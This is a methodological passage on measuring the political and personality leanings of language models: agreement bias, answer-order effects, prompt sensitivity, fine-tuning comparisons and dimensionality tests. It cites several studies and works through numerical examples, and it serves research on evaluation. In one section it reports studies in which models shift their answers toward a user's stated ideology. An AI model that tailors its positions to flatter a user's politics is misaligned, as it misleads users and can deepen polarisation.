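Measurement invariance requires that two respondents with the same θ have the same answer probabilities, whatever group they belong to. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) is an early test of this for language models. Some later work cites it under the name of Florian Dorner, a co-author.

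They first compared three models with about a million people on a 50-item personality test. Their measure of agreement bias is 0 for someone who answers ordinary and reversed items consistently, and 4 for someone who always chooses the strongest agreement. People averaged close to 0. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89% of people, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored 1.5.

In the second experiment, each model acted out 100 short character descriptions while answering a newer questionnaire. When people answer it, the items form five related groups, one for each personality trait, but the models' answers did not show this pattern. The five-trait structure scored between 0.24 and 0.58 for the language models on an index of fit where 0.95 is acceptable. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of reliability, was still at least 0.70 for all three models, so checking reliability alone would have missed the problem.

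This is strong evidence that the human scoring model does not describe these answers, but it is not a complete test of invariance. A formal test compares item parameters between groups, which makes sense only if the model fits each group reasonably well, so Sühr, Samadi and colleagues could not run one. The five-trait model also scored only 0.71 for people, on the older questionnaire. The 100 "respondents" were all role-played by a single language model, and their answers may vary differently from those of separately trained models.

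*Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) raises the more basic issue of construct equivalence, which is whether a word such as "values" means the same thing for a model as for a person. A before-and-after study can avoid part of this problem if it doesn't compare the model with voters or legislators, because its items then need to work the same way in the model before and after training, but not in humans. Testing whether they do still requires many trained copies, because one pair of models cannot provide enough data to estimate how each item works.

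### Better items and tests built for models

One possible fix is to replace the Political Compass with questions that survey researchers have tested. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn and colleagues compared the Political Compass with political statements from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of social attitudes. Survey items with a documented history avoid secret weights and irrelevant statements, such as the Compass's item on astrology, and are less likely to have loaded wording. But researchers validated them on people, so they do not solve the problem of invariance.

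The choice of items affected the results. The Political Compass exaggerated the leaning of GPT-3.5 compared with the survey items, and the two instruments ranked the models in similar but not identical orders. In one example from Faulborn and colleagues, GPT-3.5 agreed both that people who refuse available work should not expect support from society and that government should do more to provide for everyone. They attribute these opposite positions to framing, but a habit of agreeing would explain them equally well.

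Their design does guard against that habit. They had GPT-4 write a political opposite of each statement, let the models answer mostly in free text, and used a classifier to label each answer as agreement, disagreement, neutral or unrelated. For each side, they subtract the share of answers that disagree from the share that agree. The final score is

(right-wing difference − left-wing difference)/2,

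which runs from −1 on the left to +1 on the right. A model that agrees with everything scores 0. If a model goes from agreeing with 80% of left-wing and 60% of right-wing statements to 90% and 70%, and disagrees with the rest, its score stays at −0.2.

Reversed wording works only if the reversed statement is a true opposite of the original. One survey item praises a strong leader who can ignore parliament and elections. Its opposite praises a democratic leader who works with parliament and answers to the voters, a view so uncontroversial that many people on the right would accept it too. The two statements probably have different cutting points, so agreement bias may not cancel completely.

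The score can also change when a model only becomes less neutral. Suppose a model responds to 20 left-wing statements with 6 agreements, 2 disagreements and 12 neutral answers, and shows the reverse pattern on right-wing statements. Its score is −0.2. If tuning removes the neutral answers and keeps the three-to-one ratio, the score becomes −0.5. Faulborn and colleagues also discarded about a third of the answers because the classifier was not confident about them. Those answers may well have been the more ambivalent ones, in which case discarding them would make the models look more partisan than they are.

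Meyer and colleagues suggest keeping the statements and reversing the answer scale on half of them, which is an easier form of balance. In their tests, reversing the scale on every item did not help, and nobody has yet tried reversing only half. If it works, researchers would not have to write true opposites, but it would correct only a preference for one end of the scale, not a tendency to accept whatever a statement claims.

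Sühr, Dorner and colleagues want to start again with tests built for AI systems. They compare giving a chatbot a human personality test to attaching a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm: the monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. Under their proposal, researchers would first choose a model behaviour to explain, then write items for it and try them on a large sample of models. They would keep only the items whose answers fit the proposed trait, then check that the scores predict how models behave. This could fix the failure of invariance, because researchers would estimate the item parameters from models' answers.

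It would also be difficult, because many of the more than 4,500 models on one public leaderboard are probably variants of the same few base models and would add little independent information. A test of this kind would also give up the comparison with voters and legislators, which is why many researchers use political questionnaires. That loss matters less for fine-tuning, where the comparison is between two versions of one model. Röttger and colleagues recommend tests that resemble the way people use a particular application, with conclusions limited to that setting. For example, a company that fine-tunes a writing assistant could have the old and new versions draft the same opinion pieces, then count the positions each version takes and how often it takes none.

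## How much the answers depend on the prompt

If a researcher changes only the prompt and not the model's weights, any change in the score beyond sampling noise comes from the prompt. Such experiments show how much the scores in a before-and-after study could differ without any training.

### The order of the options

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. They presented the answers in many orders and recorded how often each model chose the option labelled A. On a two-option question, a model that ignored the labels would choose A half the time. All the models departed from an even split, and those with a few billion parameters or fewer often chose the same letter almost regardless of which answer it stood for. The bias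 was about as strong in instruct models as in base models.

A bias toward the first option can produce a false shift. Suppose a small model picks the first option on 80% of 20 policy questions, regardless of their content. "Support" comes first on every question and is the right-wing answer on 14 of them. The model will give about 14 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.2 = 12.4 right-wing answers. If training removes the bias, it will give about 10, which looks like a move to the left.

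Averaging over the possible orders of the answer options removes the bias, but the averaged answers may show little preference for any option. In the census experiment, most models' averaged answers were spread almost evenly over the options. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use this to explain some earlier findings about whose opinions models represent: a model with nearly random answers will most resemble whichever group has the most evenly divided answers. Training that makes answers more or less random can therefore change how closely a model resembles Democrats or Republicans. However, the census questions covered matters such as sex, income and recent births, and there is no reason to expect a model with no assigned identity to favor one answer to these. Larger models do show a political lean after averaging over orders, as Gemma 3 27B did on the Political Compass.

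The base version of Mistral Nemo is an extreme case. It always chose the first option, so Aldahoul and colleagues dropped it from their comparison of base and instruct models. Averaged over both orders of the options, it supports every policy half the time, so a scaling model would place it near the centre.

The order of the answer options matters less for most finished models. Aldahoul and colleagues shuffled the options for 31 of them and measured agreement between the answers with Fleiss' kappa. On the 2022 survey questions, 26 models scored above 0.75. But agreement can be much lower on harder material, as with GPT-3.5, which scored 0.95 on the survey questions and 0.52 on congressional bills. Order can also matter more than other small changes to the prompt. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) found that reversing the options affected Llama 2 13B about four times as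 much as adding typing errors to the questions.

### Rewording the instruction

Aldahoul and colleagues also tested five variants of their voter prompt, which began "Pretend you are a U.S. voter". Three kept the role but changed the verb, for example to "imagine". A fourth dropped the role, and a fifth asked the model to answer "as an LLM". They compared each model's answers to 92 questions under the original prompt with its answers under each variant, counting refusals and other unusable replies as a third kind of answer.

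Their measure was Cohen's κ (kappa), which corrects the agreement between two sets of answers for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose a model answers "support" to 55% of the questions and "oppose" to 45% under both prompts. Two unrelated sets of answers with these proportions would agree on 0.55² + 0.45² = 50.5% of questions. A κ of 0.7 means the model's two sets of answers agree on 0.505 + 0.7 × 0.495, or 85%, of questions, so the model changes its answer to about 14 of the 92.

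The next table gives the average κ for each kind of change. The last column converts the figures for the 33 models into changed answers, again assuming a 55–45 split.

| Change to the prompt | 33 models that mostly answered | Full set of models | Answers changed, out of 92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different verb | 0.77 | 0.67 | 11 |
| No role | 0.72 | 0.62 | 13 |
| "As an LLM" | 0.62 | 0.53 | 17 |

The 33 models are those that took a side on at least half of the questions under every variant. This rule is reasonable for comparing positions, but it excludes the models that the prompt affected most. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers could be compared on 87% of the questions with the voter role and a different verb, but on 2% without the role. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that the role-play instruction does not produce the partisan pattern. This is plausible for the models that still answer without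 the instruction, but Gemini 2.5 Pro has almost no measurable position without it.

They also describe the positions as "essentially invariant" to the choice of verb. The agreement is probably good enough to support their main finding that every model falls on the Democratic side of the voter scale. A typical model gave conservative answers to about 18% of the 46 questions in the 2022 survey, or about 8. At a κ of 0.7, about 7 answers would change. If all 7 became conservative, the conservative share would rise to about a third, still leaving a clear liberal majority.

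Rewording the prompt could by itself produce a small shift. If each of the 7 changes were equally likely to go left or right, the number of conservative answers would typically change by √7, or 2.6. Changes of up to about 5 answers, or 11 percentage points, would not be unusual. The conservative share of Llama 3.1 70B fell by 9 points between its base and instruct versions. Both versions received the questions in the same two orders, so rewording does not explain that result. But if one version had been told to "pretend" and the other to "imagine", nobody could have attributed the fall to training.

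κ cannot settle whether the position moved, because it counts changed answers and ignores their direction. Ten changes that cancel out give the same κ as ten changes to the right. To support a claim of invariance, a researcher should calculate the position separately under each wording and report the largest difference.

### Roles and arguments

Some prompts change the political content as well as the wording. *Beyond the Surface* (Kabir, Esterling and Dong, 2025) tested two small instruct models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on 126 political statements covering 12 topics. Each model answered as itself, as a liberal or as a conservative, and the prompt contained no argument, a liberal argument or a conservative one, which gave nine conditions. Another model wrote at least five arguments on each side of every statement.

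Giving a model a role, such as telling it to answer as a conservative, moved its answers further than giving it arguments for the same side. Gemma could answer from either side, while Llama often refused when the role or the argument was conservative, mostly on socially disputed topics.

These refusals left gaps in the data. Ordinary principal components analysis needs a complete table of answers, so Kabir and colleagues estimated ideal points with an item response model, which can use the answers that are present. The positions varied most across the conditions with a conservative role or argument and least across the liberal ones. A single measurement of the "conservative" Llama or Gemma would therefore depend heavily on which argument accompanied the question.

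The ideal points call for some caution because Llama's refusals clustered on particular topics, so its answers were not missing at random. Two models in nine conditions also give only 18 combinations, and if the item parameters were estimated from these alone, they would be imprecise and, as in the experiment by Wachter and colleagues, circular. The accompanying consistency scores depend only on the variance of the coded answers, so a condition with nearly all liberal answers again scores high almost by definition.

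How much a political role changes a model's answers depends on how the prompt presents the role. Bianchi and colleagues put a left-wing or right-wing role in the system prompt and asked 200 yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom. Most models, including GPT-4.1, changed few of their answers. Replacing the labels "left" and "right" with a list of positions on nine topics made little difference. But when the user's message contained four sample questions with left-wing or right-wing answers, the larger and newer models shifted substantially, especially on economics.

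Debevc and colleagues obtained very large effects from roles alone. On the Political Compass economic scale, Gemma 3 12B scored −2.73 without a role, −7.42 as a Marxist and +6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire. They placed the role directly before the question, and some of their role descriptions were several sentences long. Longer descriptions moved the larger models further than shorter ones did, but made no difference to the smaller models. The two studies used mostly different models and different questions, so the placement of the role is only one possible reason their results differ.

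Some of these effects depend on how a question is worded as well as on its political content. Bianchi and colleagues repeated their test with reversed questions, so that "yes" became the less liberal answer. A model that followed the political content should have reversed its answers, but most models shifted in unexpected ways. The researchers suspect that similar questions appeared in the models' training data. A role effect measured with questions worded in only one direction may not hold for the opposite wording.

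### Loaded words and the user's politics

People reveal their politics in how they word a question. *Framing the Narrative* tests how this wording affects the answers of ten models on ten disputed topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. One experiment changed only the politically charged terms in a question, such as replacing "undocumented migrants" with "illegal immigrants". The answers to the two versions differed by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale, in the political direction of the terms. Changing the terms reversed the side a model took in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4.2% for the three closed ones.

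A second experiment built a claim into the question, for example that immigration strains public services or that it helps the economy. The average difference was 1.14 points, but agreement bias could account for some of it. In the multiple-choice version, the model rated a statement from each side, and the researchers reversed the scores for one side. A model that chose 4 out of 5 for both statements would score 4 on one and 2 on the other, a difference of 2 points with no change in its position. The experiment with loaded terms avoids this problem because both versions ask for agreement with the same policy. The built-in claims had a particularly strong effect in free text, so agreement with listed statements cannot fully explain it.

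The third experiment put a short biography of the user before each survey question and left the question itself unchanged. Every model with enough usable answers shifted toward the user's stated ideology, whether the biography called the user liberal or conservative. Stating the user's ideology had much more effect than stating their race, gender, age or education. Agência FAPESP's *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization* (2026) similarly reports that all 21 models tested adjusted their answers to the user's declared political side.

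Many questionnaire studies give the model no information about the user. Fine-tuning could make a model more inclined to follow its users' politics without changing its answers to these questionnaires, so these studies would miss the change. To detect it, researchers would have to include stated user identities in the test, both before and after training.

### Language

Debevc and colleagues gave the Political Compass to eight models in 14 languages. Changing the language often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points on the 20-point scale, one of the largest effects they measured. The shifts were no larger for languages with little training data, such as Slovenian, than for French or German. They also rarely changed the order of the roles. In every language, a libertarian-left role stayed closer to its own corner than to the authoritarian-right one. Debevc and colleagues infer that the models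 apply roughly the same political distinctions across languages, and that translation and word choice shift the scores.

Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Same Model, Different Politics?*, compared the official English and Spanish versions of the test on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. They gave each model six roles, five of them based on Argentine political traditions, and ran every combination three times. GPT-3.5 was 1.05 points further right on economics in Spanish than in English (95% interval 0.57 to 1.51), while GPT-4o was 0.28 points further left in Spanish. GPT-3.5's shift was small on the full scale but equal to 88% of the average distance between the three models in English.

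French had a larger effect on GPT-3.5. Its scores rose by 2.24 points on the economic axis and 2.51 on the social axis, bringing both closer to zero. This could be a change in expressed politics, but less coherent answers in French would also pull both scores towards the centre. Levy Yeyati and colleagues argue that translation is an unlikely cause because they found shifts in a second language. This is not very convincing, because the French questionnaire is a separate translation and can have its own peculiarities. They acknowledge that their design cannot separate the translated questionnaire's effect from the model's.

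### Sampling noise and prompt sensitivity

A model's answers vary for two reasons: repeated runs of one prompt can differ, and so can the average answers to different prompts. Debevc and colleagues separate the two with a standard identity from probability theory:

total variance = average variance within a prompt + variance of the averages between prompts.

The first term is sampling noise, which they call response entropy, and the second is prompt sensitivity. Take one yes-or-no question and two equally common prompts. The model says yes 90% of the time under prompt A and 40% of the time under prompt B, or 65% overall. Coding yes as 1 and no as 0 gives

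- sampling noise: (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6)/2 = 0.165
- prompt sensitivity: (0.25² + 0.25²)/2 = 0.0625
- total: 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275.

About a quarter of the variance comes from the prompt. At a temperature of zero, the model always answers yes under prompt A and no under prompt B. Sampling noise disappears, but prompt sensitivity rises to 0.25 and accounts for all of the variance. Repeated runs with the same prompt would agree perfectly, but the result would depend entirely on which prompt the researcher picked.

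Debevc and colleagues found this pattern in real models. As they lowered the temperature, the total stayed roughly level for the four largest models, but more of it came from the prompt. The change was much larger in the Qwen models than in the Gemma models, whose answers were already close to all-or-nothing. The models behind the κ values for reworded instructions ran at temperature zero, so some of their changed answers may have come from questions on which the model was almost evenly divided, where a tiny change in probability can reverse the answer.

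To measure both parts, the researcher has to vary the prompt. Debevc and colleagues used 300 combinations of language, introductory text, instruction, answer labels, option order and other features for each model and role. Running every possible combination would have been too expensive, so they chose a set in which each value of a feature appeared about equally often. Sakhawat and colleagues used one standard prompt, so the low variation they found between repeated runs shows only that sampling noise was low. If a model reacted oddly to that prompt, it did so in all ten runs, and the analysis counted the reaction as a lasting difference between that model and the others.

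The split can also be used to decide how to divide a fixed number of runs between different prompts and repeats of the same prompt. Suppose a score has a standard deviation of 0.8 points between prompts and 0.6 points between repeated runs of one prompt. With m prompts and n runs of each, the standard error of the average is √(0.8²/m + 0.6²/(mn)).

| Design | Complete questionnaires | Standard error |
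|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt, 100 runs | 100 | 0.80 |
| 20 prompts, 5 runs each | 100 | 0.19 |
| 100 prompts, 1 run each | 100 | 0.10 |

Scores that vary little across prompts can still have the wrong average. When the Qwen models reasoned at length before answering, their social scores varied about 44% less across prompts than in ordinary chat, and their average economic score moved 0.33 points to the left. The two modes used different sampling settings, so the reasoning itself may not have caused either change.

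### The same prompts before and after training

More prompts always help when measuring a model once, but a before-and-after comparison usually benefits more from using the same prompts both times. If prompts again have a standard deviation of 0.8 points and we ignore sampling noise, a study that uses ten randomly chosen prompts before training and ten others afterwards will measure the shift with a standard error of 0.8 × √(2/10), or 0.36 points. The minimum detectable shift is 2.8 times that, or 1.0 point. If the study uses the same ten prompts both times, each prompt's effect cancels unless training has changed it, just as a model's quirks on particular items do.

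Averaging over different prompts still reduces the error if the researcher draws both sets at random, but detecting a shift as small as 0.3 points takes about 100 prompts in each set. Averaging does not remove a systematic difference between the sets. If the first set is in English and the second is in several languages, adding more prompts of the same kinds makes the estimated shift more precise, but the estimate still includes the effect of language.

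Training can also change how a model reacts to a prompt. Kamal and colleagues found this kind of interaction in two of their four models. The language results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o show how serious it can be. The scores are average economic scores, and the French ones were calculated from the English scores and the reported differences.

| | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −2.77 | −1.72 | −0.52 |
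| GPT-4o | −1.86 | −2.15 | −2.53 |
| Difference | +0.90 | −0.43 | −2.01 |

The newer model is further right in English and further left in Spanish and French. The average of the three differences is −0.51, which describes none of the languages well, and giving English more weight could reverse its sign. The two models are separate products, so these differences don't estimate the effect of fine-tuning. But if a fine-tuned model showed the same pattern, its economic shift would have to be reported separately for each language.

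On the social axis, however, the language changes the size of the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 but not its direction. GPT-4o is more libertarian in all three languages, by 0.4 points in English, 0.7 in Spanish and 3.8 in French.

Researchers can only detect an interaction by calculating the shift separately for each prompt. If the shifts agree within their sampling error, the average is a fair summary. If they differ in size, the study should also give the range. If they differ in direction, the study should not report the average as the model's shift.

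### Error or part of the result

Researchers can treat prompt variation as measurement error. They assume that a model has a typical position and vary the prompt to average out influences unrelated to politics. Debevc and colleagues mostly take this approach and describe their results as averages over a specified design. It suits option order and answer labels, because a model's view of taxation should not depend on whether "agree" is option A or option D.

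The average depends on the design. The 300 combinations weight the 14 languages about equally, which is sensible for comparing languages. But a company whose customers mostly write in English would need different weights to estimate the position its customers usually encounter.

The other approach treats the variation as part of what the study should measure. *Framing the Narrative* argues that an evaluation should report both a model's starting stance and how far that stance moves with the user's words and identity. It cites Bućan and colleagues (2026), who argue for measuring the range of positions a model can reach under different political roles. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) quantifies this variation by giving a model many personas and plotting the resulting positions. It measures their dispersion (how far they spread around their centre) and their coverage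 (how much of the political map they occupy). On this approach, a model's ideology is a distribution of positions across contexts, and the average position is only one feature of it.

This fits the behavioural definition of ideology that Aldahoul and colleagues adopt. It also suits the cases where people would actually encounter the variation, since a model that gives conservative answers to a conservative user is showing real behaviour rather than measurement error. But researchers who count every change of wording as a separate context can explain away any unstable result as a genuine feature of the model. Paraphrases are the hardest case because some change the political signal, as with "illegal immigrants" and "undocumented migrants", and others don't, as with "pretend" and "imagine".

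A fine-tuning study can use both approaches if the researcher decides before training which features of the prompt to average over and which to report separately. Option order and neutral paraphrases are best averaged over, while language and the user's stated politics are best reported separately. Suppose a model scores −4 with liberal users and 0 with conservative users, and training makes it less responsive to the user's politics, so that it scores −2 with both. Its average is −2 before and after training, so a study that averaged over users would report no shift, even though conservative users would now get answers two points further to the left.

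## One dimension or several

Averaging over topics can hide a shift, just as averaging over users can. A single left–right score combines answers on taxes, abortion, policing and other issues, so shifts in opposite directions may cancel out.

### Opposite shifts that cancel

Suppose fine-tuning moves a model one unit left on economics and one unit right on social questions. The questionnaire has 20 economic and 20 social items, all with a = 1.5 and b = 0, and yes is always the right-wing answer. The model starts at zero on both dimensions, so before training it gives about 10 right-wing answers to each set. After training, the probability of a right-wing answer is 0.18 on the economic items and 0.82 on the social ones, so the model gives about 3.6 and 16.4 right-wing answers. The total is about 20 both times, so a one-dimensional scaling model estimates no shift.

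The shifts cancel exactly only because the two subjects have equal weight. With a different mix of items, the same training would change the single score.

| Economic items | Social items | Right-wing answers before | Right-wing answers after | Estimated shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | None |
| 30 | 10 | 20 | 13.6 | 0.44 left |
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 26.4 | 0.44 right |

Item discrimination has a similar effect. If the social items discriminate more sharply than the economic ones in the reference group, the social answers count for more, even if the questionnaire has 20 of each.

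Counting the answers by subject would reveal the change. At a position of zero, the expected count is 10 right-wing answers in each set of 20, with a standard deviation of 2.2, so both counts after training are almost three standard deviations away. But the researcher has to know in advance which subjects to separate. Tests of dimensionality look for such groupings in the answers themselves.

### Testing for a second dimension

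The oldest tests use eigenvalues. The researcher correlates every pair of items across respondents and extracts components, each a weighted combination of items. A component's eigenvalue measures how many items' worth of variation it explains, and the eigenvalues add up to the number of items. In Aldahoul and colleagues' comparison with American voters, the first component explains 32% of the variation in 46 questions, or about 15 questions' worth.

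Yes-or-no answers are very noisy, so even a main dimension can have a share that low. The next table gives the expected shares for 46 items with a = 1.5 and b = 0, answered by a very large sample whose positions have a standard deviation of 1. In the two-dimensional cases, half of the items belong to each dimension.

| True structure | First component | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dimension | 30% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
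| Two dimensions, correlated at 0.7 | 26% | 6% | 1.5% |
| Two unrelated dimensions | 16% | 16% | 1.5% |

A first component that explains 32% of the variance is therefore about what a purely one-dimensional questionnaire would produce, but two correlated dimensions with more discriminating items could produce it too. The gap between the second and third components is more informative about the number of dimensions than the size of the first.

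Researchers can use parallel analysis to decide how many components to keep. They generate many tables of unrelated answers, each the same size as the real one, and keep only the components with larger eigenvalues than the corresponding components from the random tables. An older rule, the Kaiser criterion, keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1. This keeps too many in small samples, because chance alone produces several eigenvalues that large.

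Information criteria compare whole models by how well they fit the answers, with a penalty for each extra parameter. The size of the penalty varies, so different criteria can select different models. In *Issue-Specific Polarization and Cohesion in a Multi-Party Legislature*, Lee, Kim and Jin (2026) fitted models with one to six dimensions to votes in South Korea's National Assembly from 2004 to 2008. BIC, which had the largest penalty of their three criteria, was best with one dimension. The other two, DIC and WAIC, kept improving up to six. WAIC improved by 2,802 points with the second dimension but by only 193 to 279 with each later one, so the researchers chose two.

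A more direct test is to hide some of the answers, fit the model to the rest and check whether an extra dimension improves the predictions for the hidden ones. A dimension that only fits noise will not improve them. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, did this with 213 million ratings from Community Notes, the system in which users of the social network X write and rate corrections to posts. X places raters and notes on a single axis. Adding a second axis, which the researchers interpret as trust in institutions, improved the predictions, while a third added little.

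Their results also show how much a single axis can leave out. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X had published 71.5% of those nearest the centre of the second axis and 11.7% of those farthest from it. The notes farthest from the centre look unhelpful on the left-right axis alone, although raters at one end of the second axis found them helpful.

The last test uses residual correlations. After fitting one dimension, the researcher subtracts its predictions from the data and correlates the residuals. In the example of the two opposite shifts, if many models were trained that way to different degrees, the economic residuals would correlate with one another, and so would the social residuals.

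An apparent second dimension can also be a bent version of the first. *Partition Decomposition for Roll Call Data* (2011) shows this with a two-axis chart of a US Senate that included John Breaux and Susan Collins. The data are essentially one-dimensional because the senators form a rough U, with the most liberal and most conservative at the top and the moderates at the bottom.

### Why a few dozen models are too few

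With few respondents, chance produces large components. If 4,000 people gave unrelated answers to 60 items, the first component would account for about 2% of the variation. With 40 respondents it would account for about 8%, and with eight, about 21%. Forty language models from eight families can be closer to eight respondents than to 40 if models in the same family answer almost alike. A component that separates one company's models from the rest may then look like a political dimension.

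Model families also weaken the prediction test. If a researcher hides one Qwen model's answer, the other Qwen models' answers will help to predict it, so a dimension that only identifies Qwen models will appear useful. It would be safer to estimate the item parameters without the Qwen family, then use half of each Qwen model's answers to place it on the dimensions and predict the other half.

Some standard methods do not work with so few respondents. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, tested 29 models on 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, to find out whether its eight subject areas measure separate abilities. They could not use confirmatory factor analysis, which tests a proposed assignment of items to dimensions, because 29 models do not provide enough information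 about the correlations among 428 items.

So they simulated data of the same size to learn how often simpler tests would succeed. One test measured the share of variation in the items' leading components that the subject labels explained. Another compared residual correlations within subjects to those between subjects. The table shows how often each test detected two separate abilities.

| Correlation between the two abilities | Subject labels | Residual correlations |
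|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 37% | 26% |
| 0.8 | 79% | 55% |
| 0.7 | 97% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 84% |

Neither test found separate abilities in the real data. The labels explained 3.5% of the variation, compared with the 3.1% they would explain on average by chance if there were only one ability. But the models' rankings differed between subjects more than a single ability would predict, with a median correlation of 0.43, compared with 0.68 in the simulations. Sharma and colleagues conclude that clearly distinct abilities are unlikely but small differences remain possible.

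A political study would usually have less power than this, because it would have far fewer than 428 items. The Political Compass has 62 and the American voter survey has 46. The simulations also drew each model's abilities independently, whereas the real models came from a handful of developers. When a political study of 40 models finds only one dimension, it may have too little data to detect a second.

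### Congress and the public

According to *Why are U.S. Parties So Polarized?* (2020), Poole and Rosenthal concluded that at most two dimensions are enough to explain congressional votes throughout American history. The second matters more in some periods, such as 1963–64, when they needed it to explain votes in the Senate that passed the Civil Rights Act.

A one-dimensional model can fit votes well even when legislators' views have several dimensions. Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks (2014), in *Polarization and Ideology*, simulated legislatures whose members had preferences on different numbers of dimensions, then scaled the resulting votes. Party polarisation made the votes look lower-dimensional than the preferences behind them.

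A gap between parties can make economic and social views correlate across a chamber even when they are unrelated within each party. Suppose that views on each subject have a standard deviation of 1 within each party, and that the average Democrat is 2 units left of centre on both subjects and the average Republican 2 units right. The correlation across the whole chamber is then 2²/(2² + 1²), or 0.8. Party discipline strengthens the pattern by making members vote together even when they disagree. Aldrich and colleagues found that analysing each party separately can help to recover the true number of dimensions.

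Experiments that train left-wing and right-wing versions of a model can lead to the same mistake. The two groups differ on every subject, so almost any questionnaire will look one-dimensional when both are in the data. A researcher could look for further dimensions within each group separately.

Pooling votes can also hide dimensions of disagreement in Congress. According to *The Dimensionality of Congressional Voting Reconsidered*, votes pooled over a whole Congress often look one-dimensional, but votes on most major bills and within most policy areas do not. Moskowitz, Rogowski and Snyder found that social issues account for most of the recent growth in party polarisation, a pattern that a single score would not show.

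Ordinary citizens are less ideologically consistent than legislators. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued that few people hold ideologically consistent opinions, and that those who do mostly follow politics closely. Ibrahim and colleagues tested both claims by correlating people's social and economic positions within each of 83 countries. The median correlation was −0.015, so in a typical country, people's social views barely predict their economic views.

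The United States had the highest correlation, at +0.70, followed by Canada (+0.46) and Germany (+0.44). In Austria it was −0.47, so social conservatives there tended to be further left on economics. Measurement error does not explain the low median, since correcting for it only moves the median from −0.015 to −0.021.

The second claim held where there was a correlation to explain. Among Americans, the correlation rose from +0.15 in the third of respondents least interested in politics to +0.54 in the most interested third. The correlations in all three thirds are below the national figure of +0.70, which suggests that the respondents whose interest the surveys recorded differ from the full American sample.

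These results make American data a risky basis for a general scale. A left–right score built from American survey answers summarises Americans' views fairly well. But if the same score is used for a chatbot's answers to Austrian users, it will combine views that are usually negatively correlated in Austria.

Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest using the country figures as a benchmark before calling a language model incoherent, since unrelated social and economic positions are normal worldwide. But their correlations are measured across people, and a single model has only one social and one economic position, which is not enough to calculate a correlation. The comparison therefore requires many models or many versions of one.

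### Issue by issue in language models

A voter can look moderate because of centrist opinions, a lack of opinions, or strong opinions on both sides that offset each other. Aldahoul and colleagues argue that many language models look moderate for the third reason. They gave each model a separate score for each issue, such as abortion, climate or policing, on a scale where the average strong Democrat is 0 and the average strong Republican is 1.

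GPT-4o was close to the strong Democrats, or to their left, on nearly every issue. Mistral Large gave liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative ones on policing. Of the eight models charted, Claude was the most conservative on abortion and Gemini was the most conservative on climate.

Judging by their totals, most of the variation is instead between moderately liberal and very liberal positions, with few strongly conservative positions to offset the liberal ones. About half of the issue scores are further left than the average strong Democrat, and only about 3% are further right than the average strong Republican. The median voter is at about 0.30. The leftward skew agrees with the overall voter scale, on which every model leans left.

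Some of the exceptions may arise because the 46 questions cover eight issues, which leaves only about six per issue. Suppose a model leans equally left on every issue and has an 18% chance, roughly the typical rate, of giving a conservative answer to any question. The chance that at least three of its six answers on a given issue are conservative is 7.6%, and the chance of this happening on at least one of the eight issues is 47%. A researcher should ask a model more questions about policing before drawing strong conclusions from its conservative score on that issue.

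Free-text answers provide some evidence of offsetting positions. Aldahoul and colleagues gave several models political questions that users had asked ChatGPT, and three other models classified the replies.

| | Conservative | Neutral | Liberal | Liberal minus conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ChatGPT replies | 6.5% | 80.8% | 12.8% | 6.3 points |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13.4% | 66.2% | 20.4% | 7.1 points |

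Grok took a side far more often than the other model, although their scores in the last column are similar. It leaned conservative on war and surveillance and liberal on criminal justice and economic systems. If an update made a model like the other one take sides as Grok does, its net score would barely change. The classifiers agreed only moderately (an average Cohen's κ of 0.38), so the exact percentages are uncertain.

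### Four kinds of variation

Any analysis of dimensions describes differences among whatever the researcher treats as respondents, which may be people, models, prompts given to one model, or changes caused by training. The main axis can be different for each.

The 32% figure for the voter survey describes differences among people, because they vastly outnumber the models in that data set. The component captures the largest differences among American voters, but the models could differ from one another mainly in something else, such as capability or a tendency to agree.

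*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) treats each pair of a model and a prompt language as a separate respondent, so the same model answering in French and in Spanish counts as two. The study summarised how favourably each respondent judged political figures, using 61 categories, and plotted the first two components. Both the prompt language and the region where developers built the model affected a respondent's position. An axis from such an analysis may therefore reflect differences among models, languages or both.

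Kabir and colleagues, who studied prompts, justify using one dimension by reporting a first factor that accounts for about 40% of the variation in the answers. That is the share after rotation, which redistributes variation among the factors. Before rotation, the first factor accounted for 58%, with an eigenvalue of 70.3, compared with 13.5 for the second. They kept eight factors under the Kaiser criterion and note that these explain 100% of the variation. That result is guaranteed, because each model answered under nine prompting conditions, and nine rows of data can produce at most eight factors.

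Unrelated answers in a table of that size would typically give first and second eigenvalues of about 21 and 19. The actual first eigenvalue is far larger than its chance value and the second is smaller, so parallel analysis would keep only one factor. However, the researchers had built a liberal–conservative contrast into the roles and arguments in the prompts. The first factor mostly recovers that contrast, so it cannot show how a model's views are organised when nobody assigns it a side.

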